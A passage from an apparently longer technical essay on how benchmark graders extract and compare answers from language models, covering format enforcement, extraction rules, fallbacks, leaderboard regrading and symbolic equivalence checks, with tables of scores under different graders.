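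Enforcing a format seems to matter more for some models than Lee and colleagues' averages suggest. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking three open-weight models for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that the request always causes most of the loss in accuracy.

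The structure's complexity and the token limit also affect scores. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked models to fill in a long JSON template with their understanding of the problem, known values, approach, checked steps and answer. On 100 hard MATH problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% without the template and 88.7% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because the token limit cut off its responses. It scored 80.7% when Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Haiku's score on MATH-500 did not fall in Lee and colleagues' study, which used much simpler structures. Even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON on AIME problems, though that is a difference of only seven questions out of 133.

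These losses in accuracy are mostly avoidable if the model solves the problem before formatting the answer. In Lee and colleagues' study, a second call that only reformatted the first response significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with single-step formatting and worsened it in two. Haiku scored 82.0% in Fan's test when it reasoned in prose before writing the JSON. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) also got better results on grade-school mathematics by having a model restate its answer after the reasoning than with any of several pattern-matching methods for extracting it. However, a second call costs more and can introduce copying errors.

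Snorkel AI's *Parsing isn't neutral* (2025) reports a similar split between models. GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 did worse with rigid JSON, while scores for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini barely changed. This is a short comparison by a vendor, and its text gives no exact scores, so it is weaker evidence than the studies above.

It is also hard to enforce a format equally across providers. Lee and colleagues could enforce only JSON on closed models from providers other than OpenAI. *AusClinBench* enforced its lists of allowed values for most models but only stated them in the prompt for three newer ones. For a mathematics benchmark with one short answer per question, it is usually better to let every model reason freely and ask it to put its final answer in a simple wrapper.

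### Should a correct answer in the wrong format count as wrong?

One view is that following instructions is part of what users need from a model. A program that expects JSON may fail on a paragraph of prose, even one that contains the right number. Huang and colleagues argue that a leaderboard should use one stated protocol for every model, and in their main score they mark any answer outside the box as wrong.

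Huang and colleagues' own leaderboard shows how lenient grading can distort scores. Until October 2026, it graded the boxed answer if there was one and otherwise searched the text for an option letter, so models that ignored the instruction to box their answers were graded more leniently. One model that boxed 6% of its exam answers ranked two places above another that boxed 95%. When Huang and colleagues applied the box rule to every model, 49 of the 215 published scores moved by more than ten points.

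The opposing view is that a mathematics score should not depend on formatting skills. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 21.1% used structured response formats such as JSON for at least some questions. They recommend testing formatting skills separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting failure is not mistaken for a failure at the task. A retry should ask only for the previous answer in the right format, because a fresh attempt also gives the model a second chance to solve the problem.

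Asking for a single answer format is a poor test of instruction following, which weakens the case for penalising format failures. Qwen3 boxes its answers whether or not the prompt asks for a box, so a correct box is little evidence that it followed the instruction. The Mistral model that copied 甲 arguably followed the prompt too closely. A proper test would ask for several formats, including unfamiliar ones, and use questions easy enough that the model can almost always solve them.

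Combining problem-solving and formatting in one score also makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose one model solves 90% of the problems and formats its answers as instructed 90% of the time, while another solves 81% and always follows the format. If formatting failures are equally common among right and wrong answers, both models score 81%. The first is better for someone who will read the answers, but the second may be better for someone whose software rejects answers in any other format.

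Scoring only the content is also difficult, because the grader must decide what the model's answer was. Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a model tuned for Taiwan, scored 16.5% on Huang and colleagues' exam questions when only boxed answers counted and 47.9% when a pattern matcher searched the whole text. The second figure is probably closer to what the model knows, but a search for any option letter can also credit a letter the model never meant as its answer. A content score should therefore require one clearly stated answer, and the same rule should apply to models that used the requested wrapper.

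Publishing two scores avoids most of the dispute. The content score counts every clearly stated correct answer, and the strict score counts only those that also follow the instruction. Huang and colleagues now publish a lenient score beside their strict one, and *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) reports format and content separately. Both scores need the same denominator. *WORTH Benchmark* excluded three of 40 runs in one test because their selections were invalid or unreadable. Lyu instead counts unreadable answers as wrong, so that excluding failures can't raise a model's score.

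A format compliance rate may cover only part of the format, so it can't replace the strict score. On Linguini, 99.4% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's responses had the expected line format, but the more lenient parser still raised its score from 26.0 to 50.8.

If a table must have one ranking, a mathematics benchmark should use the content score, while a test of output for other software should use the strict score. Huang and colleagues rank by the strict score but use the lenient score to examine whether Taiwan-specific training improves knowledge of everyday Taiwan. Models with that training ranked higher on everyday questions than on exams, by an average of 6.9 places under strict grading and 15.6 under lenient grading.

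## Extracting the answer, and deciding what to do when that fails

Some responses won't follow the answer instruction, however carefully the evaluator words it. The evaluator then has to decide where else the grader should look for an answer, and what it should do if it still finds none. Both decisions can lower the scores of one provider's models by many points while barely changing another's.

### Searching for the answer

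Most extractors try several rules in order, starting with the most specific. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, used a typical sequence to grade small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. The parser takes the contents of the last box. If there is no box, it takes the text after "the answer is", and if that phrase is missing too, the last number in the response. The order matters because the last rule matches almost any response. Given "The answer is 12. Check: 12 × 3 = 36", a grader that began with that rule would extract 36 instead of the stated answer, 12.

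Math-Verify also tries specific patterns before general ones. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it starts with the last match of each pattern and returns the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression. If it can't convert a match, it keeps searching. This recovers some answers, but it could also make the grader skip an oddly written final answer and return a number from the working instead.

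The later rules usually handle few responses. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), a model solves several problems in one response, and the main rule looks under each problem's heading for a numbered answer line with a box. A second rule recovers answers from about 3% of responses, and a third, which assigns boxes to problems by position, does so for about 1%. If the model boxes an intermediate result, the third rule can match answers to the wrong problems.

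For some models, though, the later rules handle a large share of the responses. *ABCD* (2026) used a similar sequence on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. The first rule, which looks for "answer is", worked on more than 95% of responses for most models, but on only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models. Up to 30% of the DeepSeek models' answers therefore depended on looser rules. One such rule in MMLU-Pro's own code takes the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone, so it would record the pronoun in "I can't tell" as option I.

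A response may also contain only the answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* asked models for only a final answer in a box. On grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-122B left out the box in 81% of its replies and wrote just the answer, typically three tokens long. Its accuracy was 11.4% when only boxed answers counted and 40.2% when bare answers counted too. An extractor should therefore treat a very short reply as a possible answer.

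### Reading a box with nested braces

LaTeX answers often contain nested braces, as in `\boxed{\frac{3\sqrt{3}}{4}}`. A search pattern that stops at the first closing brace extracts only `\frac{3\sqrt{3` from this answer. A pattern that allows one level of nesting can match `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, but it finds nothing here because the square root adds another level. Mirzaei warns that patterns with a fixed depth fail in this way without an error message.

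The reliable method is to count braces. The program sets the count to one at the brace that opens the box, then adds one for each later opening brace and subtracts one for each closing brace. The box ends when the count reaches zero. In the example above, the count runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0.

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) contains a function that counts braces this way, but it also counts the visible braces that LaTeX writes as `\{`. If a formula has a large brace on the left and none on the right, the count never reaches zero and the function returns nothing.

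The function also starts at the last opened box. If the token limit cut the response off inside that box, the function returns nothing, even when an earlier box is complete. *Spontaneous reasoning* takes the last complete box instead. This can recover a final answer the model was about to repeat, but it can also pick up an intermediate result.

Generation settings can cause the same damage as a bad pattern. In some runs, *Spontaneous reasoning* stopped the model at its first closing brace to keep it from writing more than an answer. This cut `\boxed{(\text{C})}` to `\boxed{(\text{C}`, and the parser needed a special rule to read it. The paper disabled this setting for MATH-500, where it would have truncated fractions.

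### Which match, and which part of the response

Models often mention a possible answer before they settle on one, so most extractors keep the last match. This fails when something else follows the answer. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, 5.5% of the direct answers in *Spontaneous reasoning* included a copy of the instruction's placeholder, `\boxed{<answer>}`, usually after the real answer. In those cases, a grader that takes the last box extracts the placeholder. Questions with several solutions cause a similar problem. If a model writes "x = `\boxed{2}` or x = `\boxed{-3}`", the same grader misses the 2.

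Some extractors search only the end of the response. NVIDIA's code keeps the last 300 characters to save time. The longest answer in MATH-500 is 159 characters long, according to a comment in the code. A model that adds a few sentences after its answer can push the answer out of this window. A stricter mode for boxed answers keeps only the last 100 characters, which is too few for that longest answer.

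The same code also fails when a formula is on a separate line from its opening `\[`. It looks for "Answer:", skips any spaces and line breaks, and takes the next line that contains text. If a model writes "Answer:", then `\[` on the next line and the formula on the line after that, the code extracts only `\[`.

Reasoning models write a thinking part before their final response, and a marker separates the two. The extractor should normally search only the text after the marker, because the thinking part may mention several candidate answers. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* gives an example from Qwen3-32B in which one rule took its answer from the thinking part because it couldn't parse the final answer, which was in LaTeX and gave the option's text instead of its letter. Another rule took the last single capital letter in the response, which was the "C" in a unit.

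If the closing marker is missing, the model never finished thinking. Depending on the model, this happened in 2.8% to 6.8% of responses in that study, which had a limit of 4,096 tokens. A rule that looked for phrases such as "the correct answer is" found no answer in 43.6% of Qwen3-14B's unfinished responses. For Qwen3-8B, the rule that took the last capital letter failed to find an answer in only 4.4% of unfinished responses, but more than half of the letters it found were wrong. Treating unfinished responses as unanswered is safer, because a letter in the middle of the thinking may be an option the model was about to reject.

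The choice of rule can determine which provider scores higher. The table shows the study's scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek models, all with open weights. The strict and flexible rules come from lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used grading toolkit, and the phrase search is the researchers' own. For the last column, each model restated its answer in a second call.

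| Model | Strict rule | Flexible rule | Phrase search | Restated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3% | 33.3% | 89.6% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.7% | 33.5% | 87.6% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7% | 19.3% | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.0% | 69.2% | 63.1% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 85.1% | 83.4% | 91.1% |

Under the flexible rule, both DeepSeek models score at least 35 points above every Qwen3 model, but with the phrase search, all three Qwen3 models score higher than both DeepSeek models. The strict rule fails on nearly everything, so the problem is obvious. The flexible rule is more dangerous because someone who saw only the DeepSeek scores would have little reason to suspect it.

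### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, had a problem of this kind for months. Its tasks included 1,324 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark. The prompt contained five worked examples, and models had to end their answers the same way, with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The grader extracted the text in place of [ANSWER], converted it with SymPy and compared it with the reference answer.

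In September 2024, the user SandInTheDunes pointed out a large gap in mathematics scores between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and its base model in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. The maintainers replied that the instruction-tuned model gave good answers but did not follow the format of the examples, and that they penalized this deliberately. SandInTheDunes objected that good answers are what matter to users. The maintainers answered that users also need models that can follow examples, for instance to write data in a given layout, and that the rule exposed models trained too narrowly on one format.

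Five months later, Hugging Face replaced the grader. Its February 2025 post describes failures at every step. Extraction failed on responses such as "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars", which contain an answer but not the required sentence.

Other responses failed even though the grader had the right text. One ended with the required sentence and gave the equation `2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0`, but the grader kept only the 0. It also couldn't read 100%, intervals, matrices or some numbers in LaTeX delimiters. This weakens the maintainers' defence, because a model could follow the format in the examples perfectly and still lose the point. Some correct answers also failed at the comparison step.

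Hugging Face used Math-Verify to regrade all 3,751 models ever submitted to the leaderboard, which required changing three lines of code. On average, models were credited with solving 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points. Scores rose most in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points), where answers are often sets or matrices, and some models gained nearly 90 points on these topics.

The change in scores varied widely between providers. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models nearly tripled. Hugging Face attributes DeepSeek's rise to the boxed answers its models tend to give, which the old grader couldn't parse. NVIDIA's AceMath models took the top places in mathematics, followed by models derived from Qwen. On the overall leaderboard, which also covered other tasks, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

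The new grader changed extraction, parsing and comparison together, so we can't tell how much of the 4.66 points came from each. Hugging Face wrote Math-Verify itself and reported no human check of the newly accepted answers. Some of these could be wrong answers marked correct, but such errors are unlikely to explain why one model family's scores doubled.

The corrected ranking did not last long. On March 14, 2025, a Hugging Face user named burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard had retired.

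### What different fallbacks do to a score

The old leaderboard marked a response wrong when it could not extract an answer. Multiple-choice graders can instead pick an option at random, pick the one spelled most like the response, or use likelihoods, an older method that picks the option the model gives the highest probability.

Hasan and Lwowski compared these methods in an audit of eight benchmarks, published in November 2026. The audit covered five small open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from Google, Meta and Mistral. They first graded the stored responses with each benchmark's released code, then changed the fallback. The table shows the most points each benchmark's fallback added to any model's score, compared with marking unreadable responses wrong.

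| Benchmark | Fallback in the released code | Largest effect | Unreadable responses from that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | option with the closest spelling | +22.0 | 37% |
| OmniMedVQA | option with the closest spelling | +8.3 | 39% |
| PMC-VQA | option with the closest spelling | +9.7 | 61% |
| MMMU | random option | +8.7 | 21% |
| ScienceQA | random option | +30.3 | 84% |
| POPE | always "yes" | +2.5 | 5% |
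| MathVista | a language model extracts the answer, then closest spelling | +1.7 | 4% |
| MathVision | mark wrong | 0 | 54–69% (all five models) |

Hasan and Lwowski leave ScienceQA out of their headline figure of 22 points because most of its unreadable responses contained an answer in nearly the expected format. MathVision's figure is zero by definition, since its fallback is the baseline for the comparison. The MathVision scores could still be wrong, because more than half of the responses were unreadable and any correct answers among them received no credit.

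If a share *u* of responses is unreadable and the fallback marks a share *q* of those right, the fallback adds *u* × *q* to the score. On MMAD, the industrial inspection benchmark, 29% of the responses from Mistral's Pixtral-12B were unreadable. The fallback raised its score from 44.4% to 65.6%, so it must have marked about 73% of them right. Random guessing would have added about 14.5 points with two options and about seven with four. Choosing the closest spelling did better than random guessing here because it tends to pick the option that is more often correct.

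Hasan and Lwowski had limited MMAD responses to 16 tokens, which could have cut off some answers. When they raised the limit to 64, the fallback still added 18.3 points for Pixtral and 17.1 for Meta's Llama-3.2-11B. The main cause was therefore not the token limit, and it was not the prompt either, which asked for the option's letter.

To find out what the models had really answered, two people read MMAD responses from Pixtral and Llama. They saw the question, the options and the response, but not the correct answer or the grader's verdict. They agreed on 38 of the 40 responses that both read. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then matched the human label on 127 of 130 responses.

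The grader could not read 110 of those 130 responses. The models had chosen an option in only 23% of the 110, but the closest-spelling rule marked 72% of the 110 correct. Marking all 110 wrong was also inaccurate, because 17% gave the correct answer in words, such as "No."

Comparing the likelihoods of the answer options avoids having to read the response, but it measures which option the model finds most probable, not which one it would give in a written answer. On OmniMedVQA, a medical benchmark, Llama assigned the highest probability to "A" on 459 of 600 questions, although A was correct only 29% of the time. It scored 40.3% with this method, compared with 56.5% under the closest-spelling rule. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which many closed models' APIs don't supply.

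This evidence is limited because Hasan and Lwowski tested only open models small enough to run in compressed form on one consumer graphics card. Three of the five hardly needed the fallback on MMAD, and leading models probably need it rarely too, at least when they have enough tokens to finish.

### Errors that better compliance does not remove

Some of the largest errors in the audit came from the rules that run before the fallback. ScienceQA's grader accepts only "The answer is X.", but Llama usually wrote "The answer is (X)." The grader found no answer in 507 of Llama's responses and picked one at random, although 460 of them contained the parenthesized form. When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both forms and marked the remaining unreadable responses wrong, Llama's score rose from 44.8% to 74.3%, moving it from last to fourth of the five models.

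On PMC-VQA, another medical benchmark, the closest-spelling rule runs on every response, even when the grader has already found a letter. On 153 of 600 questions, it replaced a correct answer from Llama with a different option. This lowered Llama's score by 21.0 points, while applying the rule to unreadable responses raised it by only 2.0, so a rule that inflates scores on one benchmark can lower them on another.

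Perfect compliance doesn't guarantee a reliable score either. Hasan and Lwowski also graded Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, on MMAD. The grader found an option letter in every response, so it never used its fallback. But the model often listed the options in its thinking before answering, and the grader searched the whole response. The model scored 78.4% when the grader kept the last match and 68.9% when it kept the first. The last match agreed with the model's stated answer in all 1,666 responses that had one.

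MMAD's released code contains both versions. Of its 13 evaluation scripts, each written for one model or group of models, 11 keep the last match and two keep the first. The difference hardly mattered for models that wrote a single letter. The MMMU benchmark's original grader searches the whole response, while the grader for its successor, MMMU-Pro, searches only after the last "Answer:". Neither benchmark's paper mentions the change. Someone who compares a new model with a published score may therefore be using a different extraction rule without knowing it.

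### When only some models get the lenient rule

OpenTWBench's leaderboard shows how a well-meant fallback can distort a ranking. Until October 2026, the benchmark searched for an option letter only in responses without a box.

Let *c* be the share of a model's responses that contain a box, *s* the share of those that are right, and *l* the share of the remaining responses that the letter search marks right. The leaderboard's score was then

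*c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *l*

while the strict score is only *c* × *s*. For a model that boxes 95% of its answers, the letter search can add at most five points. For one that boxes 6%, it can add up to 94. As a result, one model that boxed 32% of its exam answers ranked six places above a model that boxed 95%.

When Huang and colleagues removed the letter search from the main score, 185 of the 215 published scores changed, 122 of them by more than a point. The median change was a drop of 2.4 points.

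If the score is meant to measure knowledge, most of the credit that the letter search added may have been legitimate. The problem is that the search can also give credit by accident. Suppose two models know 70% of the answers and say that they are unsure about the rest. On those questions, one model writes "unsure" in a box, and it scores 70% overall. The other discusses the four options without a box, and the search picks one of the letters. If that letter is right a quarter of the time, the second model scores 77.5%.

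The same imbalance can arise when the fallback is a model judge. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) first looks for a box or "Answer:" and calls a judge only if it finds neither. The judge gets the reference answer and decides whether the end of the response contains it. Using the judge only as a fallback saves money, but it means the judge never checks responses that fit the pattern. If a model boxes a correct answer in an unusual form, the code may reject it, while the judge may accept the same answer from a model that used neither a box nor "Answer:".

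A fairer approach is to run the same lenient extractor on every response. *Spontaneous reasoning* did this for its second score, and the extractor rarely changed answers that were already in the right format. For the two larger models that it ran through APIs, the extractor disagreed with the boxed answer in only two of 15,474 cases.

Careful rules can also limit accidental credit. That extractor rejects hedged answers and answers that aren't among the options, and it marks a boxed answer wrong if its letter and text name different options. The researchers based the rules on unreadable responses, without checking how each rule affected accuracy. Human raters then read 215 responses that the strict rule had rejected and the lenient one had accepted, and judged 98.1% of them correct. That figure excludes one rater who often disagreed with the other two, and including that person's ratings lowers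 it to 95.3%.

### Choosing a fallback for mathematics

Mathematics questions usually have no list of options for the grader to guess from, so the nearest equivalent is to take the last number in the response. In "each of the 4 friends pays 12 dollars, which is 3 less than before", this rule picks 3 instead of 12. It favors models that end with their answer over those that add a comment or a check afterward.

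The simplest reasonable policy is to accept all the wrappers found in the format census, treat very short replies as answers, and mark anything still unreadable as wrong. The grader should store the unreadable responses under their own label, with truncated responses separate from complete ones. The evaluator can then read them and publish the parse rate. If one provider's models account for most of the complete but unreadable responses, the extractor probably needs another rule.

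The main alternative to extraction rules is a second call that asks the model to restate its answer. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, the researchers gave each model its own earlier response, added "Answer:" and took the result as its answer. On MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, this raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points above the best extraction rule for each model. Larger Qwen3 models also scored consistently higher than smaller ones, which had not happened with the rules. The researchers take that as a sign of better measurement, though a larger model need not always score higher.

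The second call can add knowledge as well as recover an answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored about 69% on MMLU when it restated its own answers, but 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them from the same responses. Qwen3-8B is the stronger model on this test, so it probably corrected some mistakes instead of just copying the answers. When much smaller models from Google, Meta and Alibaba restated them, the scores were between 67.5% and 68.9%.

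To keep the comparison fair, every response should go through the same second call, in which the model that wrote it restates its answer. As with a retry, the model should be asked only for the answer it has already given, or for "none" if there isn't one.

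## Comparing fractions, decimals and equivalent expressions

After extracting an answer, the grader has to check whether it means the same as the reference answer. It can compare the two as text, numbers or mathematical expressions. Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}` and five models write `\dfrac{1}{2}`, `\tfrac12`, `1/2`, `0.5` and `\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)`. `\tfrac` prints a small fraction, and `\left` and `\right` fit the parentheses to their contents. All five answers are correct, but none is the same string as the reference.

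### Text, numbers and algebra

A text comparison starts by applying a list of rewriting rules. AReaL, a training system from inclusionAI, deletes spaces, drops short labels such as "k =", turns `\frac12` into `\frac{1}{2}` and rewrites simple slashes as fractions. According to a comment in its code, the rule for missing braces works on `\frac1{72}` but not on `\frac{72}1`.

The table shows what happens to the five answers under a similar list of rules, which also changes `\dfrac` and `\tfrac` to `\frac` and deletes `\left` and `\right`.

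| Extracted answer | After the rules | Same text as the reference? | Readable as a plain number? | Same value in computer algebra? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\dfrac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | yes | no | yes |
| `\tfrac12` | `\frac{1}{2}` | yes | no | yes |
| `1/2` | `\frac{1}{2}` | yes | no | yes |
| `0.5` | `0.5` | no | yes | yes |
| `\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)` | `(\frac{1}{2})` | no | no | yes |

The second answer, `\tfrac12`, fails if the rule for missing braces matches only `\frac` and runs before the rule that converts `\tfrac` to `\frac`, because the result is `\frac12` instead of `\frac{1}{2}`. The last answer fails because its parentheses remain. Deleting all outer parentheses would fix that, but it would also make the interval (1,2) look like the list 1,2.

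Rule-based graders reject some correct answers because no list of rules covers every equivalent form. *TinyV* (2025) collected examples. In one, the reference was `f(x) = 2 x` and the model wrote `f(x)=2x`. In another, the only difference was a plus sign before an infinity symbol. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that reliability varies by 41 points across widely used graders, and that how they handle spaces accounts for more of this variation than how they parse mathematics.

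A numerical comparison converts both answers to numbers and treats them as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. A basic number parser can convert `0.5` but not `\frac{1}{2}`, so the grader has to evaluate fractions first. If it does, all five answers pass. The method doesn't work directly on answers with variables, but a grader can substitute several values for each variable and compare the results.

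To check symbolic equivalence, the grader parses both answers into expressions, subtracts one from the other and uses a computer algebra system to simplify the difference. If the result is zero, the answers are equivalent. This also works with variables. For example, (*x* − 1)² − (*x*² − 2*x* + 1) simplifies to zero.

Graders can use all three methods in turn, starting with the one that needs the least computation. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) normalised both answers under two sets of rules and accepted a match under either. If there was no match, it compared the answers as numbers with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and then symbolically. It limited each symbolic check to five seconds because some model output is extremely slow to simplify.

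Symbolic comparison can fail when the parser doesn't handle a provider's notation correctly. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition problems, treats answers as different if either one fails to parse or the comparison times out. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives an example in which the reference answer was `-4n\mathrm{i}` and the model wrote `-4in`. SymPy did not treat them as equal, partly because the reference used an upright i for the imaginary unit and the model used an ordinary i.

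### How Math-Verify compares answers

According to its documentation, Hugging Face's Math-Verify library first compares the two answers as text and then checks whether they have the same structure, so that *a* + *b* matches *b* + *a*. For numerical expressions, it next checks whether the values agree to a set precision or their difference simplifies to zero. Sets, intervals, matrices and inequalities have their own rules. The Open LLM Leaderboard's old grader lacked several of these comparisons. Hugging Face reports that the old grader rejected 0.333333 for 1/3, and "k = 1" when the reference was 1.

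Math-Verify's verdict can change if the reference answer and the model's response are swapped. If the reference is the inequality 1 < *x* < 2, Math-Verify accepts the interval (1,2), but if the reference is the interval, it rejects the inequality by default. This rule prevents a model from getting credit for copying the inequality it was supposed to solve. A program that passes the response first and the reference second could grade some answers wrongly. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, which builds on the library, includes a comment warning about the order.

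hynky1999 (2025), the library's maintainer, first proposed the method with evidence from a test on 607 models' responses to the leaderboard's mathematics problems. The average score was 8.1% with the evaluation toolkit's existing grader, 12.7% with a grader from the Qwen team and 13.3% with the new method. A higher score doesn't prove that a grader is more accurate, though hynky1999 also inspected results by hand. The average scores from the two higher-scoring graders differ by only 0.6 points, so avoiding a bad grader probably matters more than choosing between these two.

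### Three scores for the same Qwen3 responses

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* shows how much the comparison method can affect scores for one family of models. The researchers had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B answer each MATH-500 problem eight times with thinking mode on, then graded the same responses in three ways.

Models were prompted to end with a line beginning "Answer:". The first grader searched the last 300 characters for that line, applied rewriting rules, and then compared the text. The second did the same but also accepted a boxed answer when the line was missing. The third was Math-Verify with its default settings. The table also includes the two models after further training.

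| Model | Stage | "Answer:" line, text comparison | Box also accepted, text comparison | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | original | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | after further training | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |
| Qwen3-14B | original | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-14B | after further training | 84.17% | 84.55% | 91.00% |

Accepting boxed answers added 59.6 points to the original 8B model's score, and switching to Math-Verify added another 18.2. The same changes added 36.7 and 22.8 points to the original 14B model's score. As a result, the 14B model led by 16.5 points under the first grader but trailed by 6.4 under the grader that accepted boxed answers and by 1.8 under Math-Verify.

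The researchers attribute the second gain to symbolic equivalence, such as recognizing `2\sqrt{2}` as `\sqrt{8}` and `\frac{1}{2}(p - q)` as `\frac{p-q}{2}`. But Math-Verify also extracts answers differently and searches the whole response, so some of the gain could come from extraction. AIME answers are whole numbers, which rarely need computer algebra to compare, and Math-Verify added only 1.3 to 3.3 points to the two models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 competitions. Most of the gain of about 20 points on MATH-500 therefore probably comes from symbolic comparison.

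It is less clear which forms caused the losses, because the researchers do not report how many of the recovered answers had each form. The post gives `\dfrac{1}{2}` as an example of an answer that text comparison misses, but the grader's rules change `\dfrac` to `\frac`. The response quoted in the post also has parentheses around the fraction, which more likely caused the mismatch.

### When training changes the format

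The further training used CRISP, which shortens a model's reasoning by teaching it to imitate the responses it gives when told to be concise, so that it becomes concise without the instruction. After 100 training steps, the 8B model's typical response to a MATH-500 problem had fallen from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050.

The 8B model appears to have improved by 66.4 points when scored with the "Answer:" grader, but to have got 3.4 points worse when scored with Math-Verify. For the 14B model, the apparent change is a gain of 49.1 points with the "Answer:" grader and a loss of 3.5 with Math-Verify.

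Both results largely reflect a change in style. The trained models used less LaTeX than before, writing 1/2 instead of a LaTeX fraction, and often gave the answer on the requested line without a box. This format worked well with the first grader. By default, however, Math-Verify recognises only numbers and simple arithmetic expressions outside LaTeX delimiters, so it missed words such as "north", option letters, and some fractions and sets written in LaTeX without delimiters.

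The researchers then added a second pass that takes the text after "Answer:", puts it in a box and gives it to Math-Verify again. This recovered 129 of the trained 8B model's 4,000 responses and 219 of the 14B model's, raising their scores to about 96.2% and 96.5%. The second pass raised the original models' scores by at most 0.73 points. With both passes, the trained 8B model scores less than one point below its original, and the trained 14B model scores between one and two points above its original.

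The same problem could affect a comparison between providers, or between two versions of one provider's model, even when the same grader scores every model.

### Why stronger models can lose more correct answers

False rejection rates can also differ between models that format their answers in the same way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based graders on responses to questions from four mathematics datasets used for training. The Verl grader relies mainly on text comparison, while the Qwen-Math grader and Math-Verify parse the LaTeX. GPT-4o's labels served as the ground truth, and they agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

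The table shows each grader's recall, which is the share of correct answers it accepted, or one minus its false rejection rate. All the answers came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The last column covers a broader dataset with questions from fields such as physics and finance.

| Grader | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
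| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

On the four mathematics datasets, about 99% or more of the answers that each grader accepted were correct, so almost all the errors were false rejections. In one of these, the reference gave the number of ways to choose four items from *n* as `C_n^4`, and the model wrote the formula *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24.

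On the MATH questions, the Verl grader was only three points behind Math-Verify, compared with gaps of 18 and 23 points in the Qwen3 rescoring. The benefit of symbolic comparison therefore depends on the model's style and on the rewriting rules, so the Qwen3 figures shouldn't be treated as typical.

Recall was also lower for stronger models. Math-Verify accepted an average of 92% of correct answers from two reasoning models, and a higher share from weaker models. Huang, Zeng and colleagues explain that the stronger models solve complex questions that the weaker ones can't, and that graders misjudge the answers to those questions more often.

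Suppose a weaker model solves 80 questions with simple numerical answers, and the grader accepts all 80. A stronger model solves the same 80 plus 20 more whose answers are long formulas, of which the grader accepts 12. The grader's recall on the stronger model's answers is only 92%, even if both models write every answer in the same style, and the stronger model's lead shrinks from 20 questions to 12. To find out whether formatting causes a difference between two providers, an evaluator should compare false rejections on questions both models answered correctly.

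Huang, Zeng and colleagues also tested whether language models could recover correct answers that Math-Verify had failed to accept. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B recovered an average of 59% of them, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. General-verifier, a smaller model trained to check answers, did better, at 86% and 90%. Running general-verifier after Math-Verify raised the share of correct answers accepted on Skywork-OR1 from 87.7% to 97.6%, while the share of accepted answers that were correct fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%.

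Language models can be much less reliable when they grade every answer themselves. *Checking the Checkers* cites one that produced 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections on MATH-500. Some also accept meaningless text. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues submitted symbols such as a single brace as answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 29.7% of them, while the larger, general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%. Extraction errors can produce such fragments, so a grader should reject any answer without letters or digits instead of passing it to a model.

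### Does Math-Verify miss \dfrac?

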